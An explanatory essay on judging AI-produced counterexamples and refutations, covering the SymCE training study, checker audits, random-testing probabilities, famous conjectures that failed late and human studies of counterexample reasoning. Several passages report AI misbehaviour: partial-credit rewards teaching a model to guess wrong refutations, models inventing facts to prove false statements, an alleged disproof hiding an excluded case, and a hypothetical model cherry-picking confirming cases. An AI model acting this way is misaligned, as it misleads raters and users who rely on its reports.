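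They then asked the small model whether each of 347 true theorems was true or false. Before training, it called only 2.6% of them false, though it ran out of space before reaching a verdict on 62%. After imitation training, it called 70% of them false. When the prompt instead asked for a counterexample, as in training, the imitation-trained model recognised none of the true theorems in any of the four repetitions. Every claim it had trained on was false, so it had learned to produce a counterexample whatever the claim.

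One of the true theorems says that if continuous functions approach a limit in a suitably strong sense, the limit is continuous too. (Roughly, a continuous function has no jumps.) The imitation-trained model tried to refute this with the functions xⁿ for x between 0 and 1. As n grows, xⁿ approaches 0 for every x below 1 but stays at 1 when x = 1, so the limit jumps. This is a famous counterexample to a similar claim that requires only that the values approach the limit at each x separately. It doesn't refute the theorem, because xⁿ doesn't meet the hypothesis of approaching its limit in the stronger sense. However large n is, xⁿ equals ½ for some x below 1, where the limit is 0. The misapplied counterexample would look convincing to anyone who remembered it from a textbook.

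If the imitation-trained model checked the 100 claims from the earlier example, its 35% find rate would give 3.5 genuine refutations on average, and its 70% false-refutation rate would give 63 wrong ones. About one in nineteen of its refutations would be genuine. The comparison is rough, because the two rates come from different prompts and the 70% comes from a single training run. But someone who measured only the find rate would have seen a slight improvement, from 30% to 35%.

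The researchers repeated the experiment with another small model, Gemma-3-4B. The share of true theorems that it recognised as true fell from 49% to 1%. The researchers report no results on true theorems for the commercial models, so the study doesn't show how far a rater could trust their refutations.

### Why partial credit discourages abstaining

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers sorted the answers to the 201 false claims into seven outcomes:

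| Outcome | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Success | Meets every hypothesis and breaks the conclusion |
| Conclusion only | Breaks the conclusion but violates a hypothesis |
| Hypotheses only | Meets every hypothesis, but the conclusion holds |
| Partial | Violates a hypothesis, and the conclusion isn't broken |
| Abstention | "NONE", meaning that there is no counterexample |
| Unreadable | Python that the checker can't run |
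| No answer | Nothing in the required format |

Before training, 55% of the answers were not in the required format. Imitation fixed the format, but the "hypotheses only" outcome, in which the supposed counterexample is a confirming instance, rose from 1% to 31%, and the model never abstained.

The researchers tried two scoring schemes for the reinforcement learning. The first gives partial credit, with 0.65 for making the conclusion false, up to 0.25 depending on the share of hypotheses the answer meets, and 0.10 for correct format. It subtracts 0.30 for answering "NONE" and 1 for an unreadable answer.

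Under this scheme, a confirming instance scores 0.35 (0.25 + 0.10). A readable answer that achieves nothing else scores 0.10, while a correctly formatted "NONE" scores −0.20 (0.10 − 0.30). Any readable guess therefore scores higher than abstaining, even if it has no chance of being right.

The second scheme gives 1 for breaking the conclusion, −1 for an unreadable answer and 0 for everything else. A readable wrong guess now scores the same as abstaining with "NONE". If a guess breaks the conclusion with probability s and is unreadable with probability u, its average score is s − u, so abstaining is better whenever s is smaller than u. After training with this scheme, the model abstained on 10% of the false claims, compared with 2% under partial credit.

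The models trained with and without partial credit found counterexamples at nearly the same rate. But when asked for a counterexample to a true theorem, the model trained without partial credit recognised 66% of the theorems as true, on average over the four repetitions, compared with 33% for the model trained with it. Neither had seen a true theorem in training. When the question was "true or false?", the averages were much closer, at 75% and 71%, and the model trained with partial credit scored higher in one repetition.

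A model that abstains more sometimes fails to refute a claim it could have refuted. One false claim in the test gives a formula for the simplest polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that √a + √b satisfies. The formula is correct only when a is not a square, but the claim omits this condition. The model trained with partial credit refuted the claim with a = 1 and b = 2. The formula then gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1 = 0, but 1 + √2 also satisfies the simpler equation x² − 2x − 1 = 0. The model trained without partial credit abstained, answering "NONE".

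Under both schemes, as the formulas are written, an answer also earns the main reward if it breaks the conclusion but violates a hypothesis, and so fails to refute the claim. This may help explain why about 11% of the model's answers were of this kind after training with partial credit.

### An audit of the checkers

A language model wrote the SymCE checkers, so they could be wrong too. One of the researchers independently judged whether each of 177 answers from the trained models was a genuine counterexample. The researcher agreed with 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections, or 97.7% of all the decisions.

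The four disagreements had different causes:

- The checker accepted an answer that met the hypotheses but didn't break the conclusion.
- The checker accepted an answer that described a field (a number system with division) incorrectly.
- The checker rejected a genuine counterexample because the prompt had told the model to write "Matrix" where the checker needed "sympy.Matrix".
- The claim was still true without the removed hypothesis, so "NONE" was the correct answer, but the checker expected a counterexample.

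The researchers say they traced none of these to an incorrect checker. That is hard to reconcile with the first, in which a checker accepted a case where the conclusion holds. With only two wrong acceptances in 101, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Only one person did the audit, so nobody knows how often a second auditor would have agreed.

### Why searching for examples suits language models

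Outside benchmarks, AI systems refuted many published conjectures in 2026. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Count Ex Machina, 2026) lists ten that AI reportedly disproved by August, including the Jacobian and unit-distance conjectures. Suvrit Sra, the mathematician behind Count Ex Machina, adds more than 15 counterexamples he found with GPT models over 12 months.

That month, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that almost all the most famous problems language models had solved were solved with examples or counterexamples. Gowers points out that many ordinary theorems can also be written in the form "there is an x such that…", so that form alone does not explain the models' success. For instance, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This says that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is such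 a sum, but nobody would call N an example, because the hard part is finding the three primes for each odd number rather than finding N.

Gowers suggests that the explanation lies in how people and models search. He describes eight methods, and thinks that four of them should suit language models very well:

- trying standard examples one after another
- building an object step by step, so that each step satisfies one more condition
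- choosing an object at random and proving that it probably works
- showing that a typical object works, because the exceptions are rare

Language models are well suited to these methods because they have wide knowledge and can make many failed attempts with little effort. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, the security expert Schneier (2026) similarly thinks the Jacobian counterexample came from a mixture of learned intuition and extensive computation.

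Three other methods depend more on judging whether an approach is making progress. They are leaving parts of the object unspecified until the argument shows what they have to be, trying to prove the claim and seeing where the proof fails, and making a guess, working out what is wrong with it and guessing again. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose" and had the impression that GPT-5.6 Pro didn't quite have it yet. It would reduce a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without clearly getting closer to a solution. A checker that reports which hypothesis failed can supply some of the diagnosis for the guess-and-correct method. Gowers doesn't say whether the eighth method, combining standard examples in standard ways, suits models.

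Gowers expected his description to become outdated quickly. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a universal claim.

### Successes without a denominator

A list of famous refutations can't show how often models refute false conjectures, because it leaves out the ones they tried and failed to refute. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding its solutions at roughly $2,000 in computing. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes suggesting that the colleague with the Grothendieck counterexample try the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. If a model tries that and makes no progress, probably nobody will announce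 it.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoided this selection by drawing 200 open conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, one from each paper. The researchers gave them all to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unresolved ones, along with the earlier attempts, to two stronger models in turn.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Unresolved |
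|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, usually for at most a dollar or two per attempt. We can't calculate a find rate because nobody knows how many of the 200 conjectures are false. If every proposed counterexample and proof were correct, between 70 and 145 conjectures would be false, and the find rate would be between 48% and 100%. But some proposals were wrong. When another copy of the same model reviewed each one, about 84% passed, and no expert has verified those that passed.

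The kinds of counterexamples fit Gowers's account. A model that reviewed them classed about 60% of those from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. It classed five of the six from the last round, which used GPT-6 Astra Pro, as nontrivial modifications of known ones. By then, proposed proofs also outnumbered proposed counterexamples.

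Many of the easy counterexamples may have refuted the conjecture as written but not as intended. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a network with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". For a substantial share of the counterexamples from the first two rounds, the reviewing model thought the authors had probably meant to exclude the case or had stated the conjecture imprecisely. The prompts had asked the models to read each conjecture as its authors intended. Such a case raises the find rate if conjectures are judged as written, and the false-refutation rate if they are judged as intended, so anyone publishing a rate needs to state which reading they used.

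Both rates also depend on the prompt. Jenne and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol not to assume that a conjecture was true and said that leaving it unresolved was far better than giving a flawed answer. Models may behave differently when a user just asks for a proof. Gonzalez and colleagues gave models two problems that asked for proofs of false statements. On one, about networks, several models invented facts to complete the proof. On the other, a grader wrote that OpenAI's o3-deep-research had done all the work needed to disprove the statement but didn't notice, and still asserted that it was true. Models probably volunteer counterexamples less often than they find them when asked.

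### What a checker changes

Now suppose a checker tests all 14 refutations in the example with 100 claims. A true claim has no counterexamples, so a perfect checker with a correct version of each claim rejects all nine wrong refutations, and the rater sees only the five genuine ones. The find rate is still 50%, but the false-refutation rate falls from 10% to 0%.

A checker about as good as those in the SymCE audit would do nearly as well. Those checkers accepted two of the 76 proposed counterexamples that the auditor judged invalid, or about 3%. At that rate, the checker would accept one wrong refutation in roughly every four batches of 100 claims, and about 95% of the refutations that reached the rater would be genuine. This assumes that checkers do as well on true claims, which the audit hardly tested.

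But a checker can't verify that someone translated the claim into code correctly. If the code omits a hypothesis, even a perfect checker may accept a case that doesn't refute the original claim.

Suppose that the translations of 4 of the 90 true claims lose a hypothesis and become false, that all the other translations are correct, and that the checker makes no mistakes. If the model refutes half of the 10 false claims and half of the 4 mistranslated ones, the rater sees 5 genuine refutations and 2 wrong ones, so 71% are genuine. A model that refuted every false statement it received would produce 10 genuine refutations and 4 wrong ones, so a better search would leave the share at 71%. With a reliable checker, wrong refutations come mainly from mistranslation.

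Mistranslation can also hide a real counterexample. For example, the claim that squaring a whole number always makes it larger is false only for 0 and 1. If the code for this claim starts at 2, the checker will reject both numbers, and the claim will seem true.

Conditions often go missing because mathematicians don't state them next to the claim. Jenne and colleagues had a model extract the definitions and assumptions needed to understand each conjecture. Even after they improved the instructions and tried stronger models, a reviewing model often judged the extracts insufficient. Some assumptions were in a paper's introduction, and others weren't written down because people in the field take them for granted.

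A program may also replace a condition it can't fully test with a weaker one. The SymCE researchers acknowledge that their checkers sometimes use rules of thumb or test only finitely many cases. Suppose a claim applies only to formulas that give a prime for every whole number n, but its checker tests only up to n = 15. The checker would accept n² + n + 17, which gives a prime for each of those values but not for n = 16. Because the claim doesn't apply to that formula, the formula can't be used to refute it.

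Count Ex Machina tries to keep such cases out by admitting a counterexample only if the refuted statement was already public, the refutation keeps all of the statement's original hypotheses, and others can verify the result independently. The collection also mentions an allegation that an AI system's supposed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups, used a kind of group that the conjecture excludes, without saying so.

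## What it shows when a claim survives every case tried

Suppose a program tries 20 cases and the claim holds in all of them. If the claim in fact fails on a fraction f of cases, and the program draws k cases at random and independently, the probability that every draw misses the failures is

> (1 − f)^k.

A claim that fails in 1% of cases has about an 82% chance of passing 20 independent random tests.

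| Share of cases on which the claim fails | 20 cases all pass | 100 cases all pass | 300 cases all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | less than 0.01% | practically never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

If a claim fails on a fraction f of cases, it takes about 3/f random cases to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. Twenty successes in a row are therefore good evidence that the claim fails on less than 14% of cases, but poor evidence against a lower failure rate.

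The rater also wants to know how likely the claim is to be false after the search has failed. That depends on p, the probability that it was false beforehand, and on the find rate s. If the search never wrongly refutes a true claim, the probability that an unrefuted claim is false is

> p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If half of 200 claims are false and a search refutes half of the false ones, 50 false claims and 100 true ones remain, so a third of the remaining claims are false.

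| Probability that the claim is false before the search | After a failed search, s = 9% | s = 50% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 48% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

OpenAI's o3-mini found counterexamples for about 9% of the wrong programs in REFUTE. At that find rate, a failed search barely changes the odds. If the search wrongly refutes some true claims, the figures rise because fewer true claims survive. With 10% of true claims wrongly refuted, the 33% becomes 36%.

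The two formulas can be combined. Twenty random cases have about an 18% chance of exposing a false claim that fails in 1% of cases. If half the claims tested are false in this way and the rest are true, about 45% of the claims that survive are false.

Repeating the same search helps less than one might expect. Gemini 3 Flash Preview refuted 47% of the false claims in SymCE on one try and 77% in eight tries. If every try had an independent 47% chance on every claim, eight tries would refute 99% of them. Some claims are harder for a given model, and those are the ones that remain unrefuted.

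### A fault that random cases don't reach

The fraction f describes only the cases that the program draws, so it can be almost zero even when a claim fails on a large and ordinary class of cases.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examines AI-written programs for graphics chips. Each program was supposed to be a faster version of a reference program, so the claim was that the two give the same output for every input. One reference program adds 64 numbers and passes the total through a function that turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The AI-written version stopped a loop one step early and added only 32 of the 64.

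On random test inputs, the numbers to be added were mostly between −0.4 and −0.1. If all 64 are −0.2, the correct total is −12.8 and the wrong one is −6.4, but the function turns both into practically zero. The fault would be obvious if all 64 were +0.2, because the outputs would be about 12.8 and 6.4, but the random inputs practically never produced positive totals. In a simulation of 400,000 output values, the two programs differed by at most 0.0005, and the test ignored differences below 0.01.

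Biberstein and colleagues found such cases by picking one position in the output and using a constraint solver to search for an input that makes the two programs produce different values there. Of 6,988 programs that had passed random testing, their tool found faults in 600, or 8.6%. Most of the 600 broke the rules for programming the chip, for instance by reading data before another part of the program had finished writing it, and 226 computed the wrong result. The total could be higher, because the tool ran out of time on 1,175 programs and couldn't handle another 1,872.

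### Conjectures that failed late

Testing every case in order, starting from the smallest, avoids this problem but has another. The first failure may be very far away.

In 1919 George Pólya considered how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, an odd count, and 10 = 2 × 5 has two, an even count. Up to 10, five numbers have an odd count (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even count (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, since 1 has no prime factors). The claim is that up to any whole number from 2 onwards, the numbers with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count. People call this Pólya's conjecture, although *Oscillation results for the summatory functions of fake mu's* (2024) points out that he only asked whether it was true.

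Pólya's conjecture is false. C. B. Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka later showed that the first failure is at 906,150,257, according to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011). A person who checked one number per second, day and night, would find no counterexample for almost 29 years.

Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that it takes at least k positive kth powers to add up to another kth power, for every k above 2. For fifth powers, that means at least five. In 1966 a computer search found four:

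> 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which a rater with a calculator can check in a minute. But there are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers from 1 to 143, so trying a few by hand was unlikely to find this counterexample. For fourth powers, the smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Mertens's conjecture is the most extreme of these. It resembles Pólya's question but leaves out every number divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. Among the remaining numbers up to x, we count those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number, and take the difference. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that this difference is never larger than √x. For example, up to 10, three of the remaining numbers have an even number of prime factors (1, 6 and 10) and four have an odd number (2, 3, 5 and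 7). The difference is 1, which is less than √10, or about 3.2.

Johnston and Trudgian (2025), in *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums*, note that every computed value obeys the Mertens conjecture. From 2 up to 10¹⁶ the difference never exceeds 0.571 × √x, so none of these values comes close to violating it. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by proving that a counterexample exists, without finding one. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, lowered the upper bound on the first counterexample to a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits, which is far too large for anyone to test directly.

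Small numbers are also misleading because there are so few of them. The mathematician Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns that appear in the first few cases and then break down, and proposed a "strong law of small numbers": "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Many different rules have to share the same few small values, so some agree by coincidence. One of his examples, which MathWorld's *Strong Law of Small Numbers* reproduces, is the formula

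> (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24) / 24.

If we join n points on the edge of a circle with straight lines, the largest number of regions we can cut it into is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1 to 5. The number doubles each time until n = 6, when it is 31 instead of 32.

### Why small cases often suffice

Zeilberger (2016), in *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law*, argues against making too much of conjectures that held in small cases but turned out to be false. One reason for caution is that mathematicians usually try small cases before they publish a conjecture, so the false ones that become famous are mostly those that small cases could not refute.

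Software testers rely on nearly the opposite idea, the *small scope hypothesis* that most faults in a program show up on some small input, so testing every input up to a modest size will catch most of them. Here, as in REFUTE, a faulty program counts as a false universal claim.

In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested how well small inputs expose faults in ten programs that store and organise data. They made between 205 and 297 slightly altered versions of each program, for example by changing "<" to "≤" or swapping two variables. They then ran every valid input up to a certain size, usually seven elements or fewer, and counted the altered versions that behaved differently from the original. This caught more than 90% of the altered versions for eight of the ten programs, and 89% and 90% for the other two. Many of the missed versions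 were probably not faulty, since some alterations don't change what a program does. They also tried random inputs drawn from the larger sizes, which did better than exhaustive testing at the next size down for only two of the ten programs.

Larger random inputs can even make faults harder to find. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing testing methods, reports that small search trees were generally enough to find faults in programs that handle such trees. For some faults, tests with larger trees took significantly more attempts. This happened when a test needed several related inputs but the random tester generated each independently.

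What counts as small varies from program to program. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the experiment with logic programs, which state the rules of a problem and leave a solver to find the answers. They measured an input's size by how many different names or numbers it contained. For a program that determines which points in a network can be reached from which others, inputs of size 1 caught 25% of the altered versions, size 2 caught 96% and size 3 caught all of them. For a labyrinth puzzle, size 6 caught 6%, size 7 caught 7% and size 8 caught 94%, so passing every test up to size 7 would have been almost no evidence that the puzzle program was correct.

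Marinov and colleagues show how such a threshold can arise. In one altered program, a loop contained a fault that mattered only when the loop ran at least twice. Trees with four or fewer elements were enough to run every line of the code, but none made the loop run more than once. With five elements, the program never stopped.

We can't generally work out the threshold in advance. Oetsch and colleagues prove that even for a simple class of logic programs, no algorithm can always decide whether passing every test up to a given size guarantees that the program is correct. But we can work it out in some cases. For example, if an argument only sorts things by their properties and has a countermodel, it must have a small one. Momtahan's *A Simple Small Model Theorem for Alloy* covers another case, models of software systems in which some kind of data is only read in, copied, compared for equality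 and output. The theorem gives a threshold for the amount of that data, and if there is no counterexample at the threshold, allowing more of the data won't produce one.

The evidence for the small scope hypothesis comes from slips that researchers inserted into working programs. An AI system's mistakes are often similar slips, such as a forgotten condition or a wrong sign, and small cases should catch many of them. But if the developer has already filtered out every claim that fails on a small case, the false claims that reach the rater are more like Pólya's. The find rate s in the formula must therefore be the rate for claims that survived any earlier filtering, which can be far lower than the rate on a benchmark.

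### Claims that no single case can test

Unlike a universal claim, an existence claim can be proved by one example and isn't refuted by one failure. Take the claim that some power of 2 begins with the digit 9. The first 52 powers, from 2 to 2⁵², all begin with other digits. These failures don't refute the claim, because it requires only one power to work. The next power, 2⁵³ = 9,007,199,254,740,992, proves it. A rater who treated the 52 failures as counterexamples would have rejected a true claim.

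Claims about limits are harder still, because no case settles them either way. Consider the sum

> 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is about 14.4 after a million terms and about 21.3 after a billion. A model might claim that the total levels off somewhere. Computing more totals can't confirm this, and it can't refute it either, because the level could always be higher than the latest total. An argument shows that the claim is false. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total eventually passes every number.

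Growth rates have the same problem. Here are three claims about the difference that Mertens studied:

| Claim about the difference | Status |
|---|---|
| It never exceeds √x. | False, as Odlyzko and te Riele proved in 1985 |
| It never exceeds some fixed multiple of √x. | Unsettled in 2021, when most experts thought it false |
| For every ε > 0, it never exceeds some fixed multiple of x^(1/2 + ε). | True, because it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026 |

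The computed values up to 10¹⁶ fit all three claims. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), Thomas Stieltjes told a colleague in 1885 that he had a proof of the second claim, but he never published one. The disproof of Mertens's conjecture did not disprove the second claim, because a value that exceeds √x may still be below 2√x or 100√x. The second claim doesn't specify the multiple, so no single value of x can disprove it.

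A statement about an infinite object can also be impossible to verify by checking finitely many cases. Suppose a model claims that the decimal digits of 1/97 never settle into a repeating pattern. The first 90 digits seem to support this, but the digits of every fraction eventually repeat, and those of 1/97 do so after 96 places. The digits of √2, which is not a fraction, never settle into a repeating pattern. Checking finitely many digits can't distinguish the two kinds of number, because a pattern might begin, or turn out to be longer, beyond the last digit checked.

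### Successes mistaken for proof

People often treat a few examples that fit a claim as proof of it. Widjaja and Vale (2021), in *Counterexamples*, gave 119 Australian pupils in years 4 to 6 the claim that increasing a rectangle's perimeter always increases its area. The pupils, many of them working in pairs, submitted 82 written responses. Most used examples to support the claim, and Widjaja and Vale credited only 8 of the 82 with a correct logical argument for rejecting it.

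Many pupils had a counterexample on the page. One group of three drew a 5 by 4 rectangle, with perimeter 18 and area 20, and an 8 by 2 rectangle, with perimeter 20 and area 16. The second has the longer perimeter and the smaller area, but at first the group didn't notice and kept listing examples that supported the claim. After finding more counterexamples, they decided that the claim was correct most of the time.

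Pupils can also take a failed search for counterexamples as proof. Widjaja and Vale describe an earlier study in which Australian and Canadian children tested a true claim about arranging the numbers 1 to 5 in a V shape. Some argued that it must be true because they had not found a counterexample. They were right, but the same reasoning would have led them to accept Pólya's conjecture, which is false.

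More training doesn't remove the temptation to start with examples that fit the claim. Some of the mathematics teachers and trainees in Buchbinder and Zazkis's study began by substituting small numbers into n² + n + 17 and getting primes, which may have convinced them for a while. Neither study measures how many adult raters would stop there. The children had had a single lesson and were dealing with a well-known misconception about area, and Widjaja and Vale acknowledge that pupils often argue better aloud than on paper. The 8 in 82 is therefore a poor estimate for adults, but it shows how little a long list of examples protects someone who expects the claim to be true.

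### One case that shows the reason

A single case can still do more than add to the list. A *generic example*, such as the pairs that showed why two even numbers have an even sum, is one case worked so that the reader can see why every other case must come out the same. Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The calculation 7 + 5 = 12 only confirms it. Now arrange the numbers in pairs:

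> 7 = ●● ●● ●● ●
>
> 5 = ●● ●● ●

Seven is three pairs with one left over, and five is two pairs with one left over. The two leftovers make another pair, so the total is six pairs with nothing left over. The same reasoning works for any two odd numbers, because every odd number is some number of pairs with one left over. In symbols, (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1).

The same sum can also support a false claim. Suppose a model outputs the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is always divisible by 4, with 7 + 5 = 12 = 3 × 4 as an example. We could make this look like an explanation too. Three pairs, two pairs and the extra pair make six pairs, which can be grouped into three fours. But the last step works only because six is even, and that depends on the numbers chosen. With 7 + 3 there are five pairs, and 10 is not divisible by 4.

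To tell the two explanations apart, the rater can repeat each step with different numbers. For 9 + 3, the first explanation still works, giving four pairs, one pair and the pair of leftovers. The second also works, because the total is again six pairs, so one repetition is not enough. The rater has to look for the step that relies on a particular number and try a case where that number changes.

Readers don't always see the general reason in a worked case. Buchbinder and Zazkis recount an example from Mason and Pimm, in which a lecturer refutes the claim that every continuous function has a slope at every point. The lecturer uses |x|, the size of a number without its sign. Its graph is an unbroken V with no single slope at the bottom. The lecturer sees |x| as standing for any graph with a corner, but students may see only one odd function. Some researchers therefore describe generic examples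 as opaque. A program that generates one should point out which features matter, since the arithmetic alone doesn't show them.

### Who chooses the cases

As with the random test of the Jacobian determinant, the first formula in this section means nothing if the model that made the claim also picked the cases. For example, a model could support the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime by correctly checking 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and skipping 9. But 25 of the 49 odd numbers from 3 to 99 are not prime, so five random draws from that range would refute the claim about 97% of the time.

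People can select only cases that fit a claim without intending to. Many of the pupils in Widjaja and Vale's study made their rectangles bigger by lengthening both sides. This always increases the area, so they could never find a counterexample that way. Counterexamples appear only when one side gets shorter while the other gets longer. A model trained on textbooks may also produce mostly cases that fit the claim, since textbook examples tend to do so.

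If the rater picks the cases, the model can't avoid those where the claim fails. But people tend to pick small, familiar numbers, so it helps to add randomly generated cases from a much wider range. The program should also show every case it draws. If it can keep drawing and display only the first 20 successes, the displayed cases have been selected for success, even though each draw was random.

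Choosing cases at random removes the selection, but it can still miss rare failures. Consider the claim that if 2ⁿ − 2 is divisible by n, and n is greater than 1, then n is prime. It holds for every n up to 340 and fails at 341, which is 11 × 31. We can check this without writing out 2³⁴¹. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2¹⁰ by 341 leaves remainder 1. So does dividing 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴. Doubling gives remainder 2 for 2³⁴¹, so 2³⁴¹ − 2 is divisible by 341. The only other counterexamples up to 1,000 are 561 and 645. Twenty random draws from 2 to 1,000 would include at least one of the three about 6% of the time, whereas a program that tried every number in that range would find all three almost instantly.

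## How people without mathematical training judge a counterexample

The number 341 refutes the claim about 2ⁿ − 2, but this helps a rater only if they accept the refutation. To do so, they have to know that one counterexample is enough, check that 341 meets the hypotheses and breaks the conclusion, and notice whether the case concerns this claim or only a similar one. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others. Most of the relevant studies tested pupils, students or teachers, so we should apply their results to lay raters with some caution.

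### Accepting that one case is enough

Some people hesitate to reject a general claim when shown a single counterexample. *Refutations and Reasoning in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Alcock and Attridge, 2023) summarises several earlier studies. Galbraith found in 1981 that some students aged 12 to 17 preferred to call such claims partially right. Zeybek observed in 2017 that trainee primary teachers with weaker deductive reasoning tended to think more counterexamples would make a refutation stronger. Ko and Knuth reported in 2013 that two of 16 mathematics students accepted both a proof of a statement and a counterexample to it.

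Written answers may exaggerate this last problem. Stylianides and Al-Murani found in 2010 that some high-attaining pupils aged 14 or 15 agreed with, or were unsure about, arguments both for and against the same claim. In interviews, these pupils recognised that the two arguments were inconsistent.

The wording of a claim may also mislead people. In conversation, people can reasonably say "birds fly" despite penguins. *Eliminating counterexamples* (Yopp, Ely and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Durand-Guerrier, who pointed out that students may read a general claim as a statement that is true for some values and false for others. Someone who reads "n² + n + 17 is prime" this way and answers "sometimes" has correctly answered a different question. The word "every" would have prevented the misreading.

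People who accept a counterexample may still find it unsatisfying. The teachers and trainees in Buchbinder and Zazkis's study agreed that n = 16 refutes the claim about n² + n + 17, but many wanted to know how the student had found it and whether there were others. One asked how to refute the claim "without just getting lucky by plugging in 16".

Zazkis and Chernoff (2008), in *What makes a counterexample exemplary?*, suggest that a counterexample convinces people when it fits the examples they already know. Buchbinder and Zazkis retell the case of Selina, a student who thought that 437 was prime because it is the product of two primes, 19 and 23. The counterexamples 6 = 2 × 3 and 15 = 3 × 5 didn't change her mind, but 77 = 7 × 11 then did. This is only one student, but her case suggests that the smallest counterexample, which shrinking aims for, isn't always the most convincing.

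A general recipe can be less convincing than a specific case. Buchbinder and Zazkis also gave teachers the false claim that if a four-sided figure has diagonals of equal length, at least one pair of its opposite sides is equal. A student called Dina refutes it by describing how to draw two equal diagonals that cross so that the four resulting parts all have different lengths, and then join the ends. Her construction is correct, but only about a quarter of the participants accepted it, and they did so by drawing the figure themselves. Many of the others wanted a sketch or a more specific example. One participant drew the figure, saw that it worked, and still asked whether a construction that wasn't specific counted as a counterexample.

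These participants all had a degree in secondary mathematics education or the equivalent, and had taken at least two university courses involving proof. A lay rater would probably find Dina's description even harder. A program could replace it with a single figure whose corners lie 1 unit to the left of a central point, 2 units above it, 6 units to the right and 5 units below. Both diagonals are 7 units long. The sides, in order, are about 2.2, 6.3, 7.8 and 5.1 units long, so neither pair of opposite sides is equal.

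### Adults looking for counterexamples themselves

Neth and Johnson-Laird (1999), in *The search for counterexamples in human reasoning*, found that people with no training in logic spontaneously look for counterexamples in at least one kind of deduction.

The adults most like lay raters took part in experiments on geometry. Hamami, Mumma and Amalric (2021), in *Counterexample search in diagram-based geometric reasoning*, tested 24 adults from the Paris area who had studied subjects other than mathematics at university. Each worked through 18 problems, half of them valid inferences. In one invalid inference, a line passes through a point outside a circle, and the conclusion is that the line crosses the circle. Participants first drew the situation and noted whether the line crossed the circle in their drawing. They then decided whether this had to be so. If they thought not, they made a second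 drawing to illustrate their answer.

About 92% of the first drawings were correct. In those cases, participants correctly judged 96% of the valid inferences and 80% of the invalid ones. When they correctly called an inference invalid, their second drawing was a counterexample 97% of the time. The adults therefore understood well what would refute an inference, even though nobody had asked them for a counterexample by name. Their main mistake was accepting invalid inferences, presumably because they hadn't found a counterexample.

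How easily people find a counterexample depends on the diagram they start from. Hamami and colleagues gave 33 adults ready-made diagrams online, with ten seconds to answer yes or no, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adults judged 73.5% of the invalid inferences correctly when a small change to the diagram would produce a counterexample, and 64.4% when it took a larger change.

Sometimes nearly everyone misses the counterexample. Suppose that point A is inside both a red circle and a blue circle, and point B is inside the blue circle but outside the red one. Must the circles cross? No, because the red circle could lie entirely inside the blue one. But someone who starts by drawing the red circle at least as large as the blue one can't find this case by sliding the circles around. They have to shrink the red circle or enlarge the blue one.

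Hamami and Amalric (2024), in *Going Round in Circles*, tested American adults online on invalid inferences about two points and two circles. Participants chose from five answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 46 people whose answers the researchers kept were right 38.3% of the time when sliding the circles was always enough to find a counterexample, but only 14.8% of the time when resizing might be necessary. On valid inferences, they were right 78% of the time.

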